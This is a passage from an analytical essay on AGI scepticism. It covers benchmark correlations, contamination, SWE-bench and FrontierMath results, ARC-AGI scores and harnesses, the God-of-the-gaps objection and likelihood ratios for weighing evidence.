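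Much of the 90 per cent could still be misleading, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, children with bigger feet have larger vocabularies, but only because they are older. Krakauer therefore estimated how much each benchmark's scores rose with release date and subtracted that rise, which is like comparing children of the same age. The average correlation was then 0.71. The formula gives (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or 77 per cent, which matches his result. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 66 per cent.

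So models that are unusually good for their time at one of these tests tend to be unusually good at the others. This is some evidence against the idea that each improvement is limited to one task, as Deep Blue's were to chess. But a general ability may not be the cause. The companies with the most money for computing and expert-written examples can improve their models' scores on all the tests at once. Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" was a better word than "intelligence" for what these benchmarks measure.

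The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the weakening of the general factor. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven from the next six months. Krakauer thinks companies had begun to specialise, for example by training some models to reason at length before answering. With only seven models in each group, this is weak evidence. The change could also come from the benchmarks. When most models score near the top of an easy test, their scores hardly differ, which weakens the test's correlations with other tests. Krakauer also looked for a second factor, but none passed the shuffling test.

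He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, so that a gain in one ability comes at the expense of another. When he removed the first component from the five-benchmark table, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the average would have been negative even without trade-offs, because the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component. What is left of a model's five scores therefore has to add up to almost zero, so if some remainders are positive, others must be negative. The average correlation is then about −0.25 for any set of models, as long as the five remainders vary by similar amounts. The pairs that stayed positively correlated, competition mathematics with graduate science and school arithmetic with programming, are more informative.

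Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* objects that researchers find the same general factor each time because every test they use has answers they can check. The essay says that LLMs lack the kind of intelligence needed for questions like "How do I live a good life?", that they write dull prose for this reason, and that the gap is as big as it was in 2022.

The point about tests is right, and it matters for AGI because much intellectual work has no answer key. The claim that the gap hasn't shrunk is much weaker, because it rests on the taste of the essay's author and a few other writers, who knew which pieces a machine had written. Nobody will know whether the gap is closing until readers judge unlabelled pieces, including work by models from several different years.

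### Strong and weak abilities

A strong general factor doesn't mean that a model is good at everything. It describes how models differ from each other, and if all of them lack the same ability, that ability adds nothing to the differences. An ability profile can show such a gap. Hendrycks and colleagues give these scores out of ten:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
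| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities, which supports the claim that LLMs are becoming broader. Ten of the thirty points it gained came from seeing and hearing, though, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero for avoiding hallucinations (false statements that LLMs present as facts), which kept their memory retrieval scores low.

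The total score can mislead because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired. The total also doesn't measure how hard the missing points are to get. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* therefore assesses whether each gap needs ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, or a change as large as the one that produced modern LLMs. The scores are also old, since in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website.

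The zero for long-term memory storage applies to a model without external tools. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it unsurprising that a model fails a memory test when the testers have switched off the tools it would use to remember. Krakauer makes a similar complaint about benchmarks in general, comparing testing a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

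Hendrycks and colleagues answer that tools like these hide a weakness. They say that giving a model a huge amount of text to read each time takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, the weakness should show up even when the model has its tools. The fairest test would be to give a model its notes and search engine and set it a month-long job. Burnell and colleagues also prefer to test the whole system, as long as the people in the comparison get the same tools.

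Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing models on their ten faculties with secret questions that outsiders have checked. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would do the same tasks, and a model's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it beats. Google DeepMind hasn't published a profile like this for any real model, and the profiles in the paper belong to imaginary systems.

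Many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found the largest gaps in tests of learning, attention, social cognition, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking, for instance whether one is remembering a fact or guessing. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of these abilities. The gaps weaken arguments that rely on benchmark scores, because learning is the ability that sceptics such as Sutton most often say is missing.

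*AwarenessBench* (2026) compared LLMs with three groups of people, and the best model beat all three groups on nine of 13 cognitive functions. But the lowest-scoring human group did 18 per cent better than the median model on metacognition and 51 per cent better on self-awareness. LLMs still have the uneven profile of abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2025. The models also differed from each other far more than the human groups did, so the best model's results are a poor guide to LLMs in general.

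### What a score can hide

All these measurements depend on the benchmarks. The best-known problem with benchmarks is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. Landgrebe and Smith describe an experiment by Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to guess it. Some commercial models could supply the missing option. Because a question has many possible wrong answers, a model that supplies the hidden one has probably seen the question before.

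Contamination may also exaggerate the general factor. If the answers to several benchmarks leak onto the internet, a model trained on more of the internet will score higher on all of them.

Even without a leak, a benchmark can also fail to measure the ability it is supposed to measure. A mathematics exam written in difficult English, for example, partly tests English. A test's construct validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found weaknesses of this kind in nearly all of them. Only 16 per cent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often can't tell whether a small lead is just due to chance.

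Companies can also tune a model to a test. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. According to Landgrebe and Smith, Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. This raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. If the ratings of ten identical versions have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high.

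SWE-bench Verified had several of these problems at once. Each task describes a real fault in open-source software, and the model has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. For a while AI companies quoted their scores on it at almost every major release, and the top scores reached about 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI's staff had examined 138 of the 500 problems, ones that a strong model often failed. Landgrebe and Smith report that the staff found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these 138, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

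Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while bad tests make it look worse. About 82 problems are flawed, so if correct answers fail on all of them, a perfect programmer would score only about 84 per cent. A score of 80 per cent could therefore come from a model that is nearly perfect at this kind of task, or from a weaker one that has memorised many solutions. OpenAI checked only problems that a model had trouble with, so the other 362 may contain far fewer flaws, but they may also be the ones that models have memorised best.

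Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code to limit contamination, when it came out. Similar models scored more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the difference is due to the newer test's longer and harder tasks rather than memory, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge even though the gap helps their argument.

The same standards apply to evidence of failure. In a 2025 article for the *New York Times*, Gary Marcus wrote that GPT-5 "couldn't count reliably" and sometimes gave absurd answers to old riddles. Zvi replied that the riddles were famous ones deliberately altered to make the familiar answers wrong, and that GPT-5 counts correctly in nearly all ordinary use. Failing a trick question shows that a model can't always do a task, but not that it can't do it at all. The altered riddles are still useful, because a model that gives the famous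 answer to a changed riddle is probably relying on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend such small changes as a check for contamination.

### Problems without an answer key

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by using new problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new ones every year, so the models that reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 can't have been trained on the answers, though they were certainly trained on many similar problems.

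FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished problems from Epoch AI, goes well beyond school competitions. The best model solved about 5 per cent of the research-level problems in its hardest tier when Epoch launched that tier in July 2025. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the test in between, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, including unpublished ones. But neither the corrections nor OpenAI's access comes close to explaining a rise from 5 per cent to nearly 100 in 14 months.

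A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but a problem listed as open may already have a published solution. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which of them are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. This literature search was useful, but it didn't show that GPT-5 could solve open problems.

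OpenAI made a much larger claim on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, the proof-checking system. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to read them.

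A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt that the reasoning is correct. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem the manuscript claims to prove, and that nobody had proved it before. They also have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving, which no program can settle. How impressive 722 successes are also depends on how many problems the model tried.

Even if only a small fraction of the manuscripts are both correct and new, those manuscripts count against the view that LLMs can only repeat or slightly vary their training data. They are weaker evidence of generality, because a company can train a model to do mathematics by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts a proof, and history, management and most of science have no equivalent of Lean.

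### Machines doing research

Research in most fields requires people to decide what to try, what counts as a good result and when to give up. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether LLMs can make these decisions. They took the research questions of two papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, before the papers were public, so that the models couldn't have read the answers. They gave the questions to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and asked the papers' authors to judge the results.

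The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

The rejections fit the objection in Experimental History better than they fit the growth in METR's horizons. That growth would lead one to expect that models could engineer a whole research project without help, which is a long and varied task. The psychologist who wrote the essay says the most important thing he learned during his PhD was "how to be bored correctly", meaning how to tell early on which ideas aren't worth pursuing. He says an LLM can find the relevant papers and run the statistics but can't tell him that his idea is dull. If researchers pick up this judgement over years of seeing their ideas fail, it may depend on lasting memory, for which GPT-5 scored zero.

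Two papers are far too few to show that LLMs lack this judgement, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The judges had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which made them well informed but perhaps hard to please. Many human researchers have their work rejected too, so a larger study would need to include results from people new to the questions. It would also need to hide from the judges which results came from machines.

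## The God-of-the-gaps objection

If LLMs turn out to have a researcher's judgement after all, sceptics may point to something else that machines can't do. Some critics think the sceptics will always find something, and compare them to believers who saw God in whatever science had not yet explained.

### Gaps in nature

Henry Drummond, a Scottish evangelist, made this complaint about his fellow Christians in *The Ascent of Man* (1894). The blog post *God of the gaps* (2011) reprints the passage, which describes "reverent minds" who search nature and science for "gaps which they will fill up with God". Ernest Barnes, the Bishop of Birmingham, used the exact phrase "God of the gaps" in 1933, and Charles Coulson, an Oxford mathematician and a Methodist, made it well known in the 1950s.

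Drummond's chapter, *Involution*, opens with a story about fossils. Geologists kept finding a fossil called Stigmaria in the clay beneath coal, and took it for a giant water weed. In the coal they found another, Sigillaria, which had a patterned stem. Then a Canadian geologist followed an upright Sigillaria trunk down into the clay and discovered that Stigmaria was its root. This discovery would have disproved any claim that the seemingly rootless trunk was a miracle.

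The extract in First Things' *Does God Live in the Gaps?* shows that Drummond's objections were religious. He argued that believers who find God only in the gaps will lose him as scientists fill them. If the gaps never close, they will find him only in the world's disorders. By reserving a few events for God, they also leave him out of all the others: "If God appears periodically, He disappears periodically." Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian, wrote from a Nazi prison in 1944 that such a God is always in retreat. Coulson advised anyone who met something unexplained to become a better scientist.

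Some believers still defend God-of-the-gaps reasoning. First Things' *God and the Gaps* points out that Christians already believe in one event without a natural explanation, the Resurrection. But they believe in it because they trust scripture, and would do so even if no scientist had ever tried to explain it. A gap in scientific explanation is much less of a problem for people who have another reason to believe what they put in it.

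### The same argument about machines

The AI version of the argument goes like this:

1. No machine can do a certain thing, such as understand a story.
2. Nobody knows how a machine could do it.
3. So it requires something that machines lack.

The conclusion could mean that today's machines lack something they need for the task, which is true almost by definition if they can't do it. It could also mean that every possible machine must lack it. That would make AGI impossible, but it doesn't follow from anyone's ignorance. The argument fails when people establish the first claim and then assert the second.

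The comparison with religion is unfair to many sceptics, because a God-of-the-gaps argument appeals to a cause from outside nature. LeCun and Sutton make no such appeal, and are trying to build what they say is missing. They also know that some physical system can do whatever people do, because people are physical systems.

The comparison also fails for some of the most sweeping sceptics. A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2024) calls it "a category mistake" to attribute thought to programs, and says that more computing power makes no difference. This claim doesn't depend on anything that machines fail to do, so it isn't gap reasoning, and no machine's performance could refute or support it.

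L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and culture, uses the phrase "human of the gaps" for the habit of defining humanity by whatever machines can't yet do. He thinks this is as misguided as the God of the gaps. In *Do Not Resign From Life*, an issue of his newsletter, he argues that although machines fly faster and farther than the swallow-tailed kite, the bird has no reason to stop flying, because it never flew to prove it was unique. In his essay *AI as a Christian Heresy*, he looks for our humanity in a capacity to receive existence as a gift, not in our abilities.

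Sacasas argues that human worth shouldn't depend on whether LLMs can think, a question he sets aside in the newsletter. He doesn't predict that machines will close every gap, so one could agree with him and still believe that AGI is centuries away.

Critics who accuse AGI sceptics of gap reasoning may mean that the sceptics argue from ignorance, that they redefine intelligence each time AI succeeds, that they ignore the failure of similar claims in the past, or that they want humans to be special. These are separate faults, and a sceptic can have any one of them without the others.

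### Arguing from ignorance

Not finding something is sometimes good evidence that it isn't there. If you empty a small drawer and don't find your keys, they almost certainly aren't in it, but you learn very little from glancing into a dark attic and not seeing them.

The philosopher Robert Larmer defends gap arguments in theology on roughly these grounds. *Larmer on God of the Gaps reasoning* (2007) quotes him as saying there is "nothing wrong with the reasoning typically involved". He argues that people who use such arguments rely on what they know about natural causes, not just on what they don't know.

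So it matters how thoroughly people have searched. Researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense by hand, in projects such as Cyc, and their failure is good evidence that this approach doesn't work. They have been training very large networks only since about 2020, so failures there are weaker evidence, though the search gets more thorough every year.

### Redefining intelligence

The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said his actual remark was that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If this is taken as a definition, AGI is impossible, because any ability a machine gained would stop counting as intelligence.

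However, people sometimes have good reason to change their minds about what a task requires. In the same book, Hofstadter guessed that only a generally intelligent program would beat everyone at chess. He imagined that such a program might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry, much like the AGI that Deutsch later described. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, and it could only play chess.

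The year before, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter had already told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, as a plane can fly without flapping its wings.

Hofstadter was wrong about machines, but he learned that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence. People could see that Deep Blue worked by examining about 200 million positions a second, which obviously wouldn't help it write a letter. It would have been stubborn to keep calling chess a test of general intelligence after that.

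The AI effect is a fault when people hear that a machine has passed a test and conclude that it was a bad test of intelligence, without looking at how the machine passed. Sceptics can avoid this accusation by specifying beforehand what kind of method would count as real intelligence.

Drummond objected that a God who acts only occasionally is absent the rest of the time, and a similar objection applies to defining intelligence as only what machines can't do. By that definition, people use no intelligence when they do arithmetic, play chess or, by now, have most conversations. It is more sensible to say, as Hofstadter did, that Kasparov was thinking and Deep Blue found a way to win without thinking.

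### Wanting to be special

Turing discussed this motive in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), calling it the "heads in the sand" objection. Its supporters think thinking machines would be too dreadful, so they hope and believe there can't be any. He expected the objection to be common among intellectuals, since they value thinking more than other people, and he thought they needed consolation more than a refutation.

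The motive is surely real. The Atlantic's *Why Christian Intellectuals Are So Unsettled by AI* argues that LLMs would unsettle traditional ideas of human dignity even if they did no practical harm. Leif Weatherby, who studies language and computing, calls the position people retreat to "remainder humanism", which defines the human as whatever machines have not taken over.

But a motive doesn't make a claim false, so it is more useful to look at the arguments than at who would like them to be true. People on both sides of this debate also have financial motives. AI companies raise money more easily if investors think AGI is near, and LeCun and Sutton have companies that do better if investors think LLMs lack something.

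### What machines were never going to do

A commenter on the post about Larmer saw the God-of-the-gaps objection as a "pessimistic induction". On this view, the believer is probably wrong because people who reasoned the same way have often been wrong before, not because the reasoning is a fallacy. The AI version is that people have often said machines couldn't do something, and then machines did it.

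Turing's 1950 paper contains an early collection of such claims. He listed 16 things that people said no machine would ever do. Here is one way to sort them:

| Things on Turing's list | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make mistakes; use words properly; make someone fall in love with it | Machines do these |
| Be resourceful; have initiative; have a sense of humour; tell right from wrong; learn from experience; behave in as many different ways as a person; do something really new | Machines do these to some extent, and people dispute how far |
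| Be kind; be friendly; be beautiful; fall in love; enjoy strawberries and cream; be the subject of its own thought | No agreed test |

Nobody has shown that any of the 16 items is beyond machines. But the items that look safest are mostly ones that nobody knows how to test, which may be why they still look safe. Those items, such as enjoying dessert, also have little to do with AGI, which requires the ability to do intellectual tasks. The items that matter most for AGI, such as learning from experience and doing something really new, are in the middle row.

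Turing also explained why people made these claims. They had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. He thought many of the limits came from how little those machines could store. People make the same mistake today if they still judge what LLMs can do by a chatbot they tried once in, say, 2023.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whose phrase "first-step fallacy" Dreyfus took up, made a more precise claim in 1960. He wrote that no existing or imaginable program could work out what "pen" means in "The box was in the pen", a sentence from a story he made up about a boy finding his toy box. A reader knows that it means a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need a universal encyclopedia to work this out, and he called the idea of giving a machine one "utterly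 chimerical".

Any good chatbot can now explain the sentence. It could have read about this example, but it can also explain new sentences of the same kind. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs broad knowledge of the world, but he was mistaken in thinking that nobody could give a machine that knowledge. Today's sceptics could similarly have identified a real gap but overestimated how hard it is to fill.

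The record is less damaging to sceptics than it looks, though. Events can disprove a claim that machines will *never* do something, but they can't prove it, because a machine might still do it later. Every such claim that has been settled has therefore turned out false, and this would be so even if most claims of this kind were true. People who collect the failures also tend to choose the funniest.

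They can also be unfair. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost to MIT's Mac Hack program. AI researchers enjoyed his defeat. Dreyfus protested that he had described only the programs of the time, which was a fair defence, since saying that no program can do something doesn't rule out a later program doing it.

### A bet with a deadline

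Claims with a date are more informative because they can prove true or false. In December 2024 Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten specified tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000).

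Seven of the tasks are things that many competent people can do, or could with training:

- follow a new film and explain its plot
- do the same with a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of reliable code for someone who isn't an expert
- translate proofs from ordinary mathematical language into a form that a program can check

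The other three are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

The bet is still open. AI has come much closer to doing several of the seven tasks since 2024, including the proofs, as OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts with Lean proofs suggest. But even if AI can do all seven, it must also do one of the three prizewinning tasks for Brundage to win. Marcus could win even if AI does almost everything on the list that an ordinary professional does. If he wins, that will be poor evidence that AGI is far away, since hardly any human could do the three prizewinning tasks either.

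The bet is still a good example of how to avoid gap reasoning. Marcus named the tasks before machines could do them, and he can't substitute new tasks when machines learn to do the original ones. The main risk is that the two bettors will disagree about what counts as Oscar quality.

### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet has gone further and built a series of tests based on his own definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Engineers can give a machine almost any amount of skill at one task by building in knowledge or letting it practise enough. AlphaGo's skill at Go, for instance, doesn't show how quickly it could learn something else.

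Chollet gives a formula for this. In a simplified form, each task contributes

skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is an average over many tasks. The difficulty of generalising is how far the task differs from what the system has already met. Suppose that two machines become equally good at the same task and both start with 10 units of built-in knowledge. One needs 10 units of practice and the other 990. If the task is equally difficult for both, the first machine's contribution is 50 times as large (1,000 ÷ 20). Nobody can calculate the real quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can find.

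He therefore designed a test that holds some of them roughly constant. In the first version of ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In each pair, some rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, every area that a green line encloses might become yellow. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. The puzzles need only the kind of knowledge small children have, such as what an object is and how to count. Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could practise on them.

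GPT-3 scored zero on this test, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 5 per cent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance. The best models now get nearly perfect scores. Zvi reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that ARC Prize has verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle.

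ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, but several rules may apply at once, or a rule may depend on the context. ARC Prize checked that at least two people had solved each test puzzle within two attempts. LLMs that answered without first reasoning at length scored about zero, and the best reasoning models scored under 5 per cent. In February 2026 Google reported 84.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

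ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. A player has to work out the aim by trying things, then plan how to achieve it. The score depends on how many moves the machine needs compared with people. Under the rule ARC Prize published at launch, the ratio is squared, so a machine that takes ten times as many moves as a person to finish a level gets 1 per cent for it. This makes low scores look worse than they are, because a machine can finish a game and still get almost nothing.

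| Version | What the solver has to do | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule that changes one grid into another | 0 per cent (GPT-3) | 98 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Find several rules that interact | Under 5 per cent | 84.6 per cent (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | 0.5 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7 per cent (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

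The early and July ARC-AGI-3 scores come from two ARC Prize Foundation pages, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) and *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, so the top score rose from almost nothing to about 30 per cent in four months and then doubled in six weeks.

Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail if examiners kept renewing their tests with unseen material, and ARC-AGI is close to the experiment they describe. Their prediction held for about five years on the first version, less than a year on the second and a few months on the third. They could answer that companies practise on the public puzzles and invent thousands of similar ones, so the secret puzzles are no longer deeply unfamiliar.

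This objection is serious under Chollet's own definition of intelligence, because practice counts as experience and outsiders don't know how much of it these models had. A score of 98 per cent after a million similar puzzles is evidence of less intelligence than the same score after ten. But practising on grids does little to prepare a model for an unfamiliar game, so at least some of what the companies did between 2024 and 2026 must have been more general than puzzle training.

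### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and helps manage what it can reread from earlier. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports both scores.

Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which favours no company and which ARC Prize uses for comparisons. It scored 99.9 per cent with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which includes features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. OpenAI says Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The Next Web (September 2026) disagreed in a headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

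The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, while the 99.9 per cent figure is better for finding out what a machine can do with the best available equipment. The disagreement over which to use is much the same as the one about whether a model should have its notes and search engine during a memory test.

The difference between the scores also shows the risk of treating a gap in performance as a missing ability. Astra already had nearly everything it needed to master unfamiliar games, and its lower score came mostly from how the software handled its record of the game. Someone who saw only the 62.7 per cent might have concluded that the model lacked some necessary ability. That conclusion would have been hasty even without the second score, because under the launch rule a machine that finished every level but took a quarter more moves than people would get only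 64 per cent (1 ÷ 1.25²).

A sceptic can reply that OpenAI's engineers supplied the missing part and so deserve some of the credit. How much this matters depends on whether their features work only for games like these. Researchers could test this by running Astra with the same features on other long tasks, or on games with a very different design. If the features help just as much there, they are part of a more general machine, as a notebook is part of how a person does long division.

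### A retreat or a better test

Chollet has twice released a harder test after machines did well on the previous one. To a critic, this looks like a God-of-the-gaps argument retreating as machines improve. ARC Prize also raised expectations for the first version, then introduced another test when the high scores came. At its launch in June 2024, it said on its website that solving the first version would at a minimum lead to a new way of programming, in which people would give a few examples of what they want and get a program.

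However, Chollet had listed the first version's weaknesses in 2019, before any machine did well on it. One was that it was not interactive, while people often solve real problems by forming a guess, trying it and learning from the result. He suggested letting the solver ask for new examples and get feedback. The games in ARC-AGI-3 go further, but they address a weakness he named more than six years earlier. Programs could also solve about half the puzzles in the first version by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Fixing that fault made the test better at measuring what it was meant to measure.

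Chollet also gave credit for the o3 result instead of explaining it away, and the definition of intelligence behind the tests has stayed the same. If he had been retreating, he would have denied that the first version ever measured anything important, or introduced a new requirement.

So the new versions are better tests, but people can still misuse them. The designers choose puzzles that are easy for people and hard for current machines, so a low score is partly a result of that choice. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, some sceptics treated the near-zero scores as a sign that progress toward AGI had hardly begun, but within a year scores were above 80 per cent.

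A sceptic who names a missing ingredient in advance, and gives a test for it, isn't making a God-of-the-gaps argument. LeCun's household robot and Sutton's assistant that keeps learning for months are both tests of this kind. The sceptic would be wrong about what mattered if such a machine were built and was still no closer to AGI, and wrong that LLMs needed the ingredient if they passed the test without it. Claims that intelligence needs "something more", with no test attached, can't be shown to be wrong in these ways.

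### How many gaps are left

Even if machines had closed every gap that sceptics named before 2020, the number of remaining gaps would still be unknown. A proofreader who has corrected 300 errors in a book may likewise have found nearly all of them or only a tenth.

Chollet proposes estimating how far AI is from AGI by how hard it has become to find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. He said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent such tasks. This is openly a gap argument, but a respectable one, because under his test the gaps can run out and people would know when they had.

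By that measure, plenty of gaps remained in March 2026, when ARC Prize could still make games that people solved but on which the best model scored 0.5 per cent. The designers needed an entirely new format, though, which suggests that they were running out of suitable grid puzzles. If they can again make a test that is easy for people but on which models score near zero, many gaps still remain. If they try for a year and can't, that will be much better evidence of progress toward AGI than another high score on an old test.

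Chollet's measure can miss some gaps, though. An easy puzzle takes a person minutes, while a new employee may take months to learn a job. Games that last an afternoon can't test that kind of learning, so machines could solve every puzzle that people find easy and still be unable to do most jobs.

People who expect future research to close the remaining gaps also face an objection. Karl Popper, the philosopher whom Deutsch follows, criticized a similar attitude in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neuroscientist John Eccles. Some materialists admitted that they couldn't yet explain the mind but promised that brain research would one day do so. Popper called this "promissory materialism" and objected that a promise about future discoveries is not an argument, and that nobody can refute it by pointing to what remains unexplained.

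Good Faith Media's *gods of the Gaps* turns the religious comparison around, describing a modern god that people seek "in the gap of what technology has not yet achieved". On this view, an optimist who answers every gap in AI's abilities with the promise that "the next model will fix it" is doing what believers did when they used God to fill gaps in knowledge.

The comparison is only partly fair, because a promise deserves more trust when the people making it have kept earlier ones. AI researchers have kept quite a few since 2020, although optimists also have a long history of failed predictions. The researchers' record is best on tasks with checkable answers, such as ARC-AGI's puzzles and competition mathematics. It gives much less reason to trust promises about lasting learning or research judgement, where nobody has yet achieved much.

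Sceptics also predict the results of research that nobody has done when they say that LLMs will stop improving, or that they will never pass the next unfamiliar test. Popper's complaint applies to these predictions too, unless they specify tasks and a date, as Marcus's bet does.

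## How to weigh the evidence

Marcus and Brundage could bet on their ten tasks because they expected different results. Likewise, an observation helps to settle an argument only to the extent that the two sides would have given it different probabilities beforehand. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

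### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that present methods extend to AGI, meaning that people could reach it by improving LLMs and the ways of training them. Somebody is about to give the best model a new kind of test. She thinks the model has a 50 per cent chance of passing if present methods extend to AGI, and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5.

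An observer might picture 400 equally likely worlds that fit everything she knows. Present methods extend to AGI in 100 of them. The model passes a test in 50 of those 100 worlds and in 60 of the other 300. If she learns that it passed, she must be in one of those 110 worlds. Present methods extend to AGI in 50 of them, so her estimate should rise from 25 per cent to about 45 per cent.

It is quicker to use odds:

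new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 25 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 2.5 to 3, and 2.5 / (2.5 + 3) is again about 45 per cent. If the model then passes a second test with the same ratio, the odds become 6.25 to 3, or about 68 per cent.

That last step is correct only if the tests are independent, meaning that under either hypothesis, passing one doesn't make passing the other more likely. If the second test repeats the first one's questions, a model that passed before will pass again under either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 45 per cent. Most pairs of AI results fall between these two cases. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and leaked answers can raise several scores at once. If the second pass has a ratio of only 1.3 once she knows about the first, her estimate rises to 52 per cent.

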